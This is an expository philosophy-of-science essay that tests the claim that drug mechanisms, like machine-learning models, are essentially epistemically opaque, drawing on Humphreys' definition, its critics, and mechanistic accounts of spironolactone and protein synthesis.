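# Epistemic opacity and the mechanisms of drug action

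## The argument that drug mechanisms are opaque

A drug's mechanism of action is the process by which it produces its effect in the body. In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the parts and steps that matter for justifying or understanding its result. The opacity is essential if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to overcome it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed the idea for computer simulations, and others have since applied it mainly to machine learning.

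Emanuele Ratti and Lena Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, a preprint of 2025, argued that it fits drugs as well. The argument takes up three sentences of a footnote, which the two philosophers kept word for word when they reworked the paper as *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026). Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The mechanism of action of a molecule can be extremely complex, with millions of entities and activities.
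2. No human is likely ever to understand such a mechanism fully through a mechanism sketch (a description with gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill) or a mechanism schema (an abstract outline with blanks for known parts) alone.
3. It is reasonable to compare this complexity with that of a machine-learning model, or with that of optimisation, the process that adjusts the model to reduce its error.
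4. So mechanisms of action are, at least in practice, essentially epistemically opaque.

Ratti and Zuchowski word the argument cautiously. They grant that mechanisms of action do not look essentially opaque "at first sight", and they present the argument as one that somebody could make. But the conclusion in step 4 covers all drug mechanisms without exception. The first step is only that a given mechanism *can* be enormously complex, which does not show that drug mechanisms in general are.

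They raise the matter because the philosopher Alex London compared opaque medical AI with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing why they work. That comparison would be weaker if ignorance about drugs were temporary and ignorance about AI permanent.

### Mechanisms, targets and the two halves of pharmacology

The meaning of "mechanism" is fairly settled in the philosophy of science. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) describes a mechanism as typically consisting of entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon. In its simplest example, a drug binds to a receptor, and the binding triggers an effect.

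That simple picture leaves out much of how spironolactone, an old treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure, works. The hormone aldosterone makes the kidney retain sodium, and water follows the sodium. Aldosterone binds to a receptor inside certain kidney cells, and the bound receptor switches on genes for the channels and pumps that carry sodium back towards the blood. Spironolactone occupies the same receptor without switching the genes on. The cells then make fewer channels and pumps, more sodium and water leave in the urine, and the patient's swelling and blood pressure go down.

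That account starts with a molecule and ends with a patient. Holt (2023), in *CC4*, an entry in an open pharmacology textbook, likewise treats a drug's mechanism as observable at the molecular, cellular and organ levels. Holt adds that it may take several mechanisms to explain the effects of a single drug.

Spironolactone binds to the aldosterone receptor, and pharmacologists think it acts through that receptor, which they call its target. *Exploring DrugCentral* describes a database that links 1,905 drugs to 724 protein targets. Enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, make up 34.9% of the targets. Another 15.7% are G protein-coupled receptors, which sit in the cell's outer membrane and pass on signals from outside, and 14.6% are ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through. Many drugs have just one target on record. *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic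 modulation in drug development* covers a larger collection of up to 7,341 approved and experimental drugs, of which 54.7% target a single gene (in effect, the protein the gene codes for).

A drug database's entry for a mechanism of action can be one line long. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* describes how the curators of ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules, link each drug to the target responsible for its effect on a disease. The cancer drug cantuzumab mertansine has two links because it inhibits the protein tubulin and binds to another protein, Mucin-1. Where nobody knows the mechanism, the curators enter "Unknown", and for some drugs they enter only a loose label such as "Laxative". The US Food and Drug Administration will approve a drug without a known target mechanism, according to *Drug target ontology to classify and integrate drug discovery data*.

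This bears directly on step 1. One can state that spironolactone blocks the aldosterone receptor without listing millions of parts, so Ratti and Zuchowski must mean something much wider, presumably everything that happens between the binding and the change in the patient. They cite no source for the figure of millions. It is easy to reach if one counts every molecule, since a 25-milligram tablet of spironolactone holds roughly 36 billion billion of them. But the account above includes only about ten kinds of entity. A fuller account would include many more, but the number depends on where one stops, which they do not specify in the footnote.

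How pharmacologists divide their subject also affects the count. Pharmacokinetics covers how the body absorbs, distributes, chemically alters and gets rid of a drug. Pharmacodynamics covers what the drug does to the body, and "mechanism of action" normally refers to this side. After someone swallows spironolactone, its level in the blood peaks within a few hours. Most of it travels attached to blood proteins, and the liver converts it into other compounds, some of which also block the aldosterone receptor. Those processes are pharmacokinetic, while the blocked receptor and the lost sodium are pharmacodynamic effects. The US labelling rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) has separate headings for mechanism of action, pharmacodynamics and pharmacokinetics.

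Ratti and Zuchowski do not say whether their millions include the pharmacokinetic part, which is also needed to explain why a particular dose helped a particular patient.

### Neural networks, weights and training steps

The models at issue in step 3 are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard layered kind. It consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. A weight therefore sets how strongly one neuron influences another. The designers choose the number of neurons and their layout, but training determines the final weights.

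Training begins with an initial set of weights, usually random. In the type of training that Stein and Raidl discuss, the learning algorithm runs through examples whose right answers are already known, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs differ from those answers. Each training step slightly adjusts the weights in a direction that should reduce the loss.

The simplest case has a single weight, which multiplies the input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The output is then 2, which misses by 4, and the squared loss is 16. Raising the weight from here initially reduces the loss at a rate of 16 per unit. With a step size of 0.05, the algorithm raises the weight by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large models work on the same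 principle, but they have billions of weights, and the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others.

Ratti and Zuchowski hold that opacity affects both the trained model and the optimisation that produced it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that only the trained network is opaque, and that the training procedure is transparent enough that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. Stein and Raidl reply in effect that even with full access to the procedure, researchers cannot explain much of what happens during training. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its examples suddenly starts, much later, to answer new ones correctly.

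These positions are closer than they look. The rule for each step is as clear as the arithmetic above, but researchers do not understand the path that billions of weights take when the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly.

### Where the argument could fail

Steps 1 and 2 are about human limits and would support the conclusion equally well if AI did not exist. Step 3 adds an argument by analogy. Many philosophers accept that machine-learning models are essentially opaque, and if drug mechanisms are about as complex, they should count as opaque too. This works only if complexity is what makes the models opaque, and the footnote contains no argument for that.

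It also gives no evidence for step 2, though Ratti had done so before. In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, a draft for a 2018 conference, Ratti and López-Rubio measured the complexity of a mechanistic model by the number of entities and activities that someone has to fit together. They relied on the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who found that people reasoning from diagrams of mechanical systems work out the motion of the components one at a time, and that their earlier inferences fade from working memory as later ones come in. Ratti and López-Rubio concluded that nobody could foresee how changing one step in a very large biological diagram would affect all the others, even with notes and computer simulations.

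Hegarty's findings are good evidence that nobody can hold a large mechanism in mind at once. They are weaker evidence that a research group cannot understand such a mechanism by studying one part at a time over years.

The argument therefore depends heavily on what it means to "fully understand" a mechanism. For Ratti and López-Rubio, a model is intelligible to the extent that its user can anticipate the effects of changing a step, so intelligibility is a matter of degree. A doctor who expects spironolactone to raise a patient's potassium understands the drug in part. If anything short of full understanding counts as opacity, then nearly everything in biology is opaque, and the conclusion is true but not very interesting. Humphreys' definition instead concerns knowledge of the relevant elements, so a defender of the argument would have to say which elements of a drug's mechanism are relevant.

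The words "essentially" and "in practice" are also hard to reconcile. The definition that Ratti (2026) quotes from Humphreys in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* concerns what is impossible for a knower of a given nature. "In practice" usually refers to a weaker barrier, one of size, time or tools. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls an AI system opaque in practice when the sheer numbers of data, weights and connections make it so, and opaque in principle when no human, developer or user, may be in a position to understand it. Ratti and Zuchowski could mean that the opacity of drug mechanisms is permanent for all practical purposes, but if they mean only that nobody can remove it with present methods, "essentially" is the wrong word.

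It is also unclear whether the two kinds of complexity are alike. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that scientists have no agreed meaning for "complexity". They trace the difficulty of understanding training to three features of how the weights change: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback from one step to the next, and sensitivity to the training data. Ratti and López-Rubio, by contrast, count components. A drug mechanism and a neural network could each have millions of parts and still be hard to understand for different reasons.

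## Humphreys' definition of epistemic opacity

Humphreys set out the idea in a 2004 book on computational science, where he discussed computer simulations, programs that work out step by step how a system such as the climate changes over time. In a passage quoted in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), he says that in many simulations the link between the first state and the last is opaque because people cannot directly inspect or check most of the steps. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) gives the example of someone who stops a simulation halfway and looks inside, but cannot reconstruct how it reached that state or predict what it would do next.

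The exact definitions came five years later, in a dispute. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that computers push humans away from the centre of science. Before the 1940s, he wrote, theoretical scientists had no way to automate the route from theory to application so that parts of it were completely out of human reach. He then defined two kinds of opacity:

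- A process is **epistemically opaque** to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is **essentially epistemically opaque** to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Humphreys' definition of opacity became broader between the 2004 book and the 2009 article. In the book, a simulation is opaque because *most* of its steps cannot be inspected. Under the 2009 definition, one unknown relevant element is enough, however well the agent knows the rest. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) still start from the older wording in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

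### The parts of the definition

Humphreys defines opacity as a property of processes, which are things that happen. He insists that code in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes that equations, algorithms and theorems are not opaque in themselves. Drugs are an awkward case because a run of a simulation is a single event, while a drug's mechanism of action is a pattern that recurs in many patients. One can know the pattern without knowing everything that happened in any one patient.

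The same process can be opaque to one person and not to another. In the comments under *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), a reader asked whether the term also applied to refrigerators and pasteurised milk, since he did not know how those worked either. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent. With a drug, the agent might be the patient, the prescribing doctor or a research pharmacologist.

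Plain opacity depends on what an agent X knows at a given time, so X can remove it by learning. The definition of essential opacity doesn't mention a time. San Pedro reads essential opacity as the special case in which X's capacities, which he assumes do not change, prevent X from ever having full knowledge.

Humphreys does not define "epistemically relevant elements", though he notes in a footnote that they depend on the kind of process. He gives an example from mathematics, where one reader of a proof may need a particular step to accept the theorem while another finds the step too trivial to mention. Durán and Formanek (2018) give a similar example from computing in *Grounds for trust*. Someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may accept its output as correct without checking its inner workings again. If she knows the rest of the hardware equally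 well and writes a very short program in machine code, the program's run is not opaque to her at all.

Durán and Formanek point out that whether a process is essentially opaque "given the nature of X" depends on the meaning of "impossible". If only logical contradictions are impossible, no simulation is essentially opaque, because a human could know a million billion steps without contradiction. If the impossibility is metaphysical, one has to say what the essence of a human is, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. If it is physical, the answer depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for an everyday reading on which humans have finite time, space and minds, and they think Humphreys meant such practical limits.

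### Knowing each step and knowing them all

A little notation makes the definitions easier to compare. Let R(P) be the set of relevant elements of a process P, and let K(X, e, t) mean that X knows element e at time t. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ¬ means "not", and ◇ means "it is possible, given X's nature, that". Then:

- P is opaque to X at t when ∃e ∈ R(P) ¬K(X, e, t). There is a relevant element that X does not know at t.
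- P is essentially opaque to X when ¬◇∃t ∀e ∈ R(P) K(X, e, t). X could never reach a time at which X knew every relevant element.

Humphreys does not mention time when he defines essential opacity, so the "∃t" is an interpretation, and its position matters. X might be capable of any of the following:

- learning any given element: ∀e ∈ R(P) ◇∃t K(X, e, t)
- learning every element at some time or other: ◇∀e ∈ R(P) ∃t K(X, e, t)
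- knowing every element at the same time: ◇∃t ∀e ∈ R(P) K(X, e, t)

Being able to learn any one step of a process, being able to go through every step, and being able to know all the steps at once are different abilities. A person can read any book in a national library, but cannot read all of them in a lifetime. The same person can read every sentence of a long novel without ever knowing all the sentences at once. So a process can be essentially opaque even if a human could learn any single step of it. Simulations are opaque in this way because they involve so many additions and multiplications, although each one is easy.

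A person can also know many things at once without thinking of them all at once. Most adults know the multiplication table even when they are thinking about something else. Similarly, someone could know all the parts of a mechanism and still be unable to think them through together, so Hegarty's findings about working memory do not by themselves show that a mechanism is essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense.

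### How long it would take to check a run

Suppose someone checks one computational step every second, without sleeping, for 80 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so they would check about 2.5 billion steps. Checking a run of 10^15 steps (a million billion) would take about 400,000 such lifetimes. A computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes the run in under twelve days.

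Runs of this length are ordinary. Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. On one processor, a low-resolution version needed about four hours to simulate a month of climate. Assuming the processor performed a billion steps a second, which is reasonable for a rough estimate, a simulated month took about 14 trillion steps, and 10^15 steps covered just under six years. Scientists have run coupled climate models over 400 simulated years. With the same number of steps per simulated month, a run that long would take about 27 million lifetimes to check.

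Humphreys extends the claim from single humans to groups, but the calculation supports it less well there. Eight billion people checking one step a second each would get through 10^15 steps in about 35 hours. Nobody is going to organise this, and no participant would know more than a tiny part of the run. But whether humans can check it therefore depends on what people can practically arrange, as well as on how long they live.

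The calculation weakens the drug argument more. Ratti and Zuchowski refer to "millions" of entities and activities, but a person going through one every second would finish a million in less than twelve days. So that number cannot put a mechanism beyond human reach in the way that 10^15 steps do for a simulation.

They could answer that a second per element is far too short for biology, and they would be right. The rule for every computational step is in the program, so checking a step is just arithmetic, but finding out what a protein does in a cell takes experiments. If each element took six months, a million would take half a million years of work. That is far too much for one person, but a field with 20,000 researchers could finish in 25 years. Whether the mechanism is essentially opaque then depends on whether X is a person or a field.

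The result also depends on what counts as one element, which is the basis of one of Beisbart's objections to Humphreys. A 400-year climate run with a half-hour time step has about seven million time steps, and someone could glance at a summary of each in 81 days. The same run has about 7 × 10^16 single operations. Scientists can know something about all the time steps, which are plainly relevant. Nobody can know all the operations, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, it is hard to show that scientists are ignorant of something relevant.

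### Whether good software design removes opacity

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, accepts that nobody can check every path through a large program, but denies that anybody needs to. Competent engineers divide a program into components that people can understand and correct one at a time. Simulation developers who skip this work and rely on kludges (ill-understood patches that make the program run for now) end up with software that nobody can follow. Newman cites a study of a large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. On this view, the opacity comes from bad practice and is not essential.

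Durán and Formanek reply that good practice creates opacity too. Software engineers deliberately divide programs into parts that hide most of their details, which keeps the programs manageable. A ready-made square-root routine, for example, is useful largely because the programmer who calls it does not see the steps inside it.

This seems right, but it does not fully answer Newman's point. Dividing up a program reduces the number of steps a scientist has to check to find a mistake, even though it does not greatly reduce the number of steps in a run. Newman therefore has a good case that many simulations need not be opaque if the relevant elements are the ones people need for finding mistakes, but not if they are all the steps that produced the result.

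His remedy is not available for drugs in any case, because no engineer designed the body and pharmacologists have to work with whatever divisions it has.

### Knowledge without understanding

Beisbart thinks Humphreys' definition is unclear and too narrow. It is unclear because "knowing" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Durán and Formanek had tried to fix this by treating a simulation run as an argument whose steps someone would have to access and check. Beisbart replies that this reduces opacity to the familiar problem of verification, checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Programmers cannot verify a simulation by hand, so they test it on cases with known answers.

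The charge of narrowness rests on a thought experiment. A super-scientist called Susan knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked that each computation is correct. She knows that a certain variable rose above 1 at one step, and she has the values of all the variables at the step before. But she may not grasp that it rose *because* three of those earlier values were high enough. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. The simulation is therefore not transparent to her, even though she knows all the relevant details.

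Beisbart therefore starts again from the ordinary sense of "opaque" and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On this account, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it for the first time find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

The climate model HadCM3 predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why it made this prediction fairly easily, since they know the model's starting state and equations and have good reason to think that the program solves those equations correctly. Understanding why is much harder, because they would have to infer, for example, how the figure would change if the model represented clouds differently, or which changes to the model would lead to a rise of 0.32 metres.

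Other philosophers have also been broadening the notion of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder cite Eric Winsberg, who calls climate models opaque to the degree that modellers do not fully understand why the models succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder apply his notion to simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

Beisbart grants that it helps when scientists change the cloud settings and run the model again, but this takes a lot of computing time, and from experience with such runs people mostly learn the direction of an effect, not its size.

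Defenders of Humphreys have a better reply. His 2004 book already described transparency as the ability to break a process into steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with the others" (quoted in Greif, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*). If the connections between steps count as relevant elements, then Susan does not know all the relevant elements, and the simulation is opaque to her by Humphreys' own definition. This accounts for her ignorance of how the steps connect. It does not account for her ignorance of what would have happened in a different run, because that is not an element of this run, so Beisbart's notion is broader.

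Beisbart's notion of opacity would suit the drug argument better in one way, since it is close to the test of intelligibility that Ratti and López-Rubio apply to mechanisms. But Beisbart defines opacity in terms of difficulty, and rejects a definition in terms of impossibility because it would leave no way to overcome opacity. Anyone who adopts his notion can say that drug mechanisms are very hard to understand, but it doesn't support calling them "essentially" opaque.

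### Limits outside the agent, and degrees

Humphreys and many later philosophers trace opacity to something about the agent, such as a lack of skill, a failure to follow good practice or human nature. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that agents' limits cannot explain all opacity in simulations and machine learning, because some of it neither arises from those limits nor changes when they do.

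Lost information might be an example. An AND gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If a computer keeps an output of 0 and overwrites the inputs, they could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Without some other record, no later observer, however clever, can tell which. Similarly, many biological measurements destroy the cell, so nobody can observe what it would have done next.

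Greif defends the relative view by treating opacity as a condition of particular agents facing particular processes in real circumstances. This works as a reply to the AND gate example, because someone who had recorded the gate's inputs in time would know them, so the gate is opaque only to people who came too late to do so.

A purely logical reply is also possible: if nobody can know an element, then X cannot know it either, whatever X's nature is, so Humphreys' definitions still count such cases as opaque. But Alvarado's complaint is about the explanation of the opacity, and it looks correct, since the problem with the AND gate is not that humans are slow at arithmetic.

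San Pedro objects to treating opacity as a yes-or-no matter. X may know more of a process today than last year, two people may know different amounts of it, and one process may be harder for X to know than another. It is natural to say that the opacity differs in each case. Essential opacity is then the level below which X cannot reduce the opacity of a given process. Humphreys had allowed for degrees of opacity by mentioning that readers could define "partially" and "fully" opaque processes for themselves.

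San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L swinging under gravity g. Its angle θ from the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as an equation that a computer has to solve numerically, in many small steps. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) the difference is less than 0.2%. An expert can then replace sin θ with θ and solve the equation on paper:

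θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which someone releases the pendulum. Every step is now open to view, and San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity and sometimes remove it completely.

The obvious objection is that the expert has swapped one process for another. The numerical run is as opaque as before, and the formula is inaccurate for large swings: at 60 degrees, θ is about 21% bigger than sin θ. Humphreys had already accepted that opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an analytic solution. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can mean the whole activity of choosing, simplifying and solving a model, which includes the simplification. He also considers whether the opacity has merely moved into the expert's knowledge, and leaves that question partly open. Mathematicians can solve the full equation exactly with elliptic functions, so whether the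 pendulum is transparent depends on which functions the agent is comfortable with.

Degrees of opacity are still useful for drugs, but they need a measure. The simplest is the share of relevant elements that X does not know. After a lifetime of checking a run of 10^15 steps, X would still not know 99.99975% of them. For a drug, the share again depends on what counts as an element.

### What could be relevant in a natural process

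All these authors are mainly concerned with computations, and a computation is normally meant to justify something. A climate simulation, for example, derives a figure for the sea level from assumptions about the climate, and a scientist who doubts the figure can ask whether each step was correct. Durán and Formanek build this idea of justification into their reading of Humphreys. They hold that a process has epistemically relevant elements only if it is a justification, and that these elements are the steps of its argument. A mere chain of causes and effects therefore has none.

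A drug acting in a body does not justify any claim. When spironolactone occupies the aldosterone receptor, the kidney cell is not deriving a conclusion, and no step in the process can be incorrect in the way that a sum can. On Durán and Formanek's reading, a drug mechanism is therefore neither opaque nor transparent, and Ratti and Zuchowski's conclusion does not follow. Their footnote does not discuss this problem.

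Humphreys' own wording is broader, because he defines opacity for processes in general. One of his comparisons is with scientific instruments, which are physical systems. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether users must know what happens inside an instrument before they can trust its display. So a physical process can have epistemically relevant elements when someone uses its outcome as evidence. Drugs are occasionally used this way. Doctors have used a patient's response to spironolactone to test for excess aldosterone, and the drug's mechanism is then part of the reason for believing the diagnosis. But most people who take the drug use it as a treatment.

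A defender's more promising argument appeals to understanding. Beisbart notes that types of processes are not in themselves epistemic, and that the aims of an investigation determine what is relevant. He adds that an experiment does not justify its outcome either, yet it can still be opaque if scientists struggle to understand why the outcome arose. The same could be true of a drug. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which is about computing systems, allows physical structures to count as relevant elements along with mathematical facts and reasons, and receptors and ion channels are physical structures.

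That leaves the choice of which ones. There are at least three candidates:

- *Every causal event between the dose and the effect.* This makes drug mechanisms hopelessly opaque, but also a boiling kettle. It may not even capture what people want to know. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water, and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of tape.
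- *The steps that explain why the drug has its usual effect.* For spironolactone, the short account of the receptor, the genes, the channels and the sodium may cover most of them.
- *The steps that one needs to predict what will happen to a particular patient.* This set is larger, because it includes the patient's liver, kidneys, diet and other medicines.

Beisbart warns against letting relevance depend on what the agent cares about, since a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who lost interest in it. We can avoid this by defining relevance relative to a fixed question, whether or not the agent is curious about it. A patient who has never wondered why potassium rises on spironolactone still does not know the steps that explain it. But with the question fixed, the number of relevant elements depends on that question, so a figure of millions for the whole body is no longer very informative.

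Schliesser applies Humphreys' idea to nature as well as computing. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases Humphreys' opacity as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. He says the process can be computational, social or natural, and that people recognised such opacity long before computers. His example is "sympathy", for centuries the name of a supposed mechanism in nature and in the mind. People could see where it began and ended, but not how it worked. A companion essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, cites the theologian William Paley for the same idea. Paley wrote in 1802 that nature's contrivances surpass human ones to a degree that "exceeds all computation". The essay also cites Spinoza, who held that we do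 not know most of nature's mechanisms.

This paraphrase fits a drug well. The tablet is a known input, lower blood pressure is a known and desirable output, and the doctor cannot watch the steps between them. But it fits because Schliesser replaces "epistemically relevant elements" with "steps", which omits the question of which steps matter.

His historical example also supports less than the drug argument needs. Stoic philosophers explained the link between the moon and the tides by sympathy, and nobody explained it properly until Newton did so with gravity. The process was opaque to the Stoics in Humphreys' plain sense, because they did not know the relevant steps at the time, but it was not essentially opaque to humans, because Newton was able to explain it.

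## What sketches and schemas of mechanisms leave out

In the second step of their argument, Ratti and Zuchowski hold that nobody is likely to fully understand a very complex mechanism through a sketch or a schema alone. Many philosophers of biology now use these two terms as *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defined them. A sketch differs from a schema in that nobody can yet supply the details it leaves out.

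### Schemas and sketches

A standard example of a schema is the "central dogma" of molecular biology:

DNA → RNA → protein

DNA and RNA are chains of chemical units called bases, and a protein is a chain of amino acids. A cell copies a stretch of its DNA into RNA, which determines the order in which the cell joins amino acids into a protein. The schema "DNA → RNA → protein" leaves out almost all of the detail, but biologists can supply it. They can replace "DNA" with the sequence of a given gene and "protein" with the matching order of amino acids, and they can describe the chemistry behind each arrow. Machamer and colleagues care about the arrows as much as the words. Each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap even when biologists know all the parts.

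A description with such gaps is a sketch. Scientists often cover the gaps with filler terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives "activate", "cause" and "inhibitor" as examples. "Inhibitor" is common in pharmacology. When a database lists a drug as a "tubulin inhibitor", pharmacologists may be able to explain in detail how it stops tubulin from working, or they may have no idea, and the entry is the same in both cases. So one cannot always tell a schema from a sketch by reading it, because the difference depends partly on what people know at the time. The encyclopedia adds that the distinction may be too sharp, since the completeness of a mechanism's description is always a matter of degree.

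A schema's abstraction (how much detail it leaves out) is different from its scope (how many cases it covers), though the two are easy to confuse. The central dogma holds for most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses the schema is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. Machamer and colleagues point out that these viral schemas are as abstract as the central dogma but much narrower in scope.

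The schema "a drug binds to a receptor, and the binding triggers an effect" covers many drugs and explains very little about any of them. But nobody needs one schema for all drugs, and the weakness of this one is not evidence that a schema for spironolactone would fail.

### Where a field stops

Every part of a mechanism has parts of its own. A nerve cell's electrical signal depends on sodium channels, pores that let sodium into the cell. Each channel is a protein with a corkscrew-shaped section that carries positive charges. When the voltage across the membrane changes, the section turns and the pore opens. Biologists rarely go on to describe the atoms in the corkscrew or the electrons in those atoms.

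Machamer and colleagues call this stopping "bottoming out". A field bottoms out at the parts and activities its researchers accept as unproblematic for their purposes. In 1999, when Machamer and colleagues were writing, molecular biologists usually stopped at large molecules, small molecules and ions. They stopped at four kinds of activity: mechanical ones such as fitting and turning, electrochemical ones such as bonding, energetic ones such as diffusion, and occasionally electromagnetic ones such as the conduction of nerve impulses.

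This reduces the number of entities an account of a drug has to mention, since a molecular biologist can explain spironolactone without mentioning electrons. But a convention about where to stop does not show that the omitted levels are irrelevant. If it did, a doctor could make any blood-pressure drug transparent by deciding that "it lowers blood pressure" was basic enough. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw note in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations* that mechanists who want explanations to be objective cannot leave the stopping point to taste or interest.

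### Two diagrams of protein synthesis

In the early 1950s, biologists did not know how a cell puts a protein's amino acids in the right order. Machamer and colleagues compare two diagrams from those years.

The biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a sketch of how cells make proteins in 1953. It shows how the molecule ATP supplies energy, how the cell activates amino acids, and how they become part of a protein in particles called microsomes, which later turned out to contain ribosomes. The sketch is incomplete because it doesn't show what puts the amino acids in order, and it includes neither DNA nor RNA. Zamecnik left out DNA even though, as he recalled in a 1999 letter, his group had known since 1944 that it must have some role.

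The molecular biologist James Watson drew the other in February 1954. The physicist George Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA helix. Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA rather than directly on DNA, so he moved the holes to the RNA. The bases around each hole would determine its shape, each amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would bond. The order of the bases would fix the order of the amino acids. Watson's diagram supplied the step that Zamecnik's lacked, and it agreed with the evidence at the time.

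The idea that holes in ribosomal RNA determine which proteins are made was wrong. In 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin reported that the bases in DNA differed greatly between species, while those in RNA, most of which is in ribosomes, were very similar. If ribosomal RNA is much the same everywhere, its holes are too, and they could hardly produce very different proteins.

The real mechanism involves two other kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence. Each transfer RNA brings a particular amino acid, and its bases pair with those of the messenger through weak hydrogen bonds. The ribosome holds everything in position, whichever protein the cell is making. Watson was right that the order of bases in RNA fixes the order of amino acids, but he was wrong about how it does so.

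Craver and other mechanists would call Watson's diagram a how-possibly account. It describes parts and activities that could have produced the phenomenon, while a how-actually account describes the ones that actually produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "how-actually-enough" instead, because how much accuracy people need depends on their purpose.

Machamer and colleagues stress that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct. This is awkward for Ratti and López-Rubio, who measure intelligibility by whether someone can anticipate the effects of a change. Someone who had mastered Watson's diagram could have worked out how changing the bases would alter the holes, but would still have been wrong about how cells make proteins.

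### How much detail is enough

Several philosophers have accused mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. If mechanists did believe this, they would have trouble accounting for ordinary science, where good explanations leave out most of what scientists know.

Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists don't need to make that claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view, an explanation must contain some detail about what happens inside the mechanism, and a complete one would contain all the relevant detail and nothing else. They call this ideal "Salmon completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. An incomplete explanation can still be good, since otherwise nobody would ever have explained anything. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, likewise argues that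 an explanatory model should include only causally relevant detail, even in simulations on the scale of Blue Brain.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction. Scientists usually want to explain a general phenomenon. An explanation of how cells make proteins, for example, has to describe what many cells have in common, so it must leave out much of what differs between them.

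Relevance depends on what one is trying to explain, and Craver and Kaplan make this precise by means of contrasts. One asks why a phenomenon has one feature *rather than* another. Krickel and colleagues set out a procedure for answering such questions, which Krickel had developed with Matej Kohár. Their example is a nerve cell whose electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

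1. Find the mechanism that produces the 30-millivolt peak.
2. Find the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
3. Among those, pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two that all the mechanisms with higher peaks share.

To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we list the relevant differences between the two cases. Suppose someone asks why a protein has the amino acid glycine at a certain position rather than alanine. Three bases in the messenger RNA specify each amino acid. Those for glycine begin with GG and those for alanine begin with GC, and the last base can be anything. The protein therefore has glycine because the second base is G rather than C. This explanation leaves out the ribosome, even though the protein couldn't be made without it, because the ribosome would have been the same in both cases. It leaves out ATP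 and thousands of other things for the same reason.

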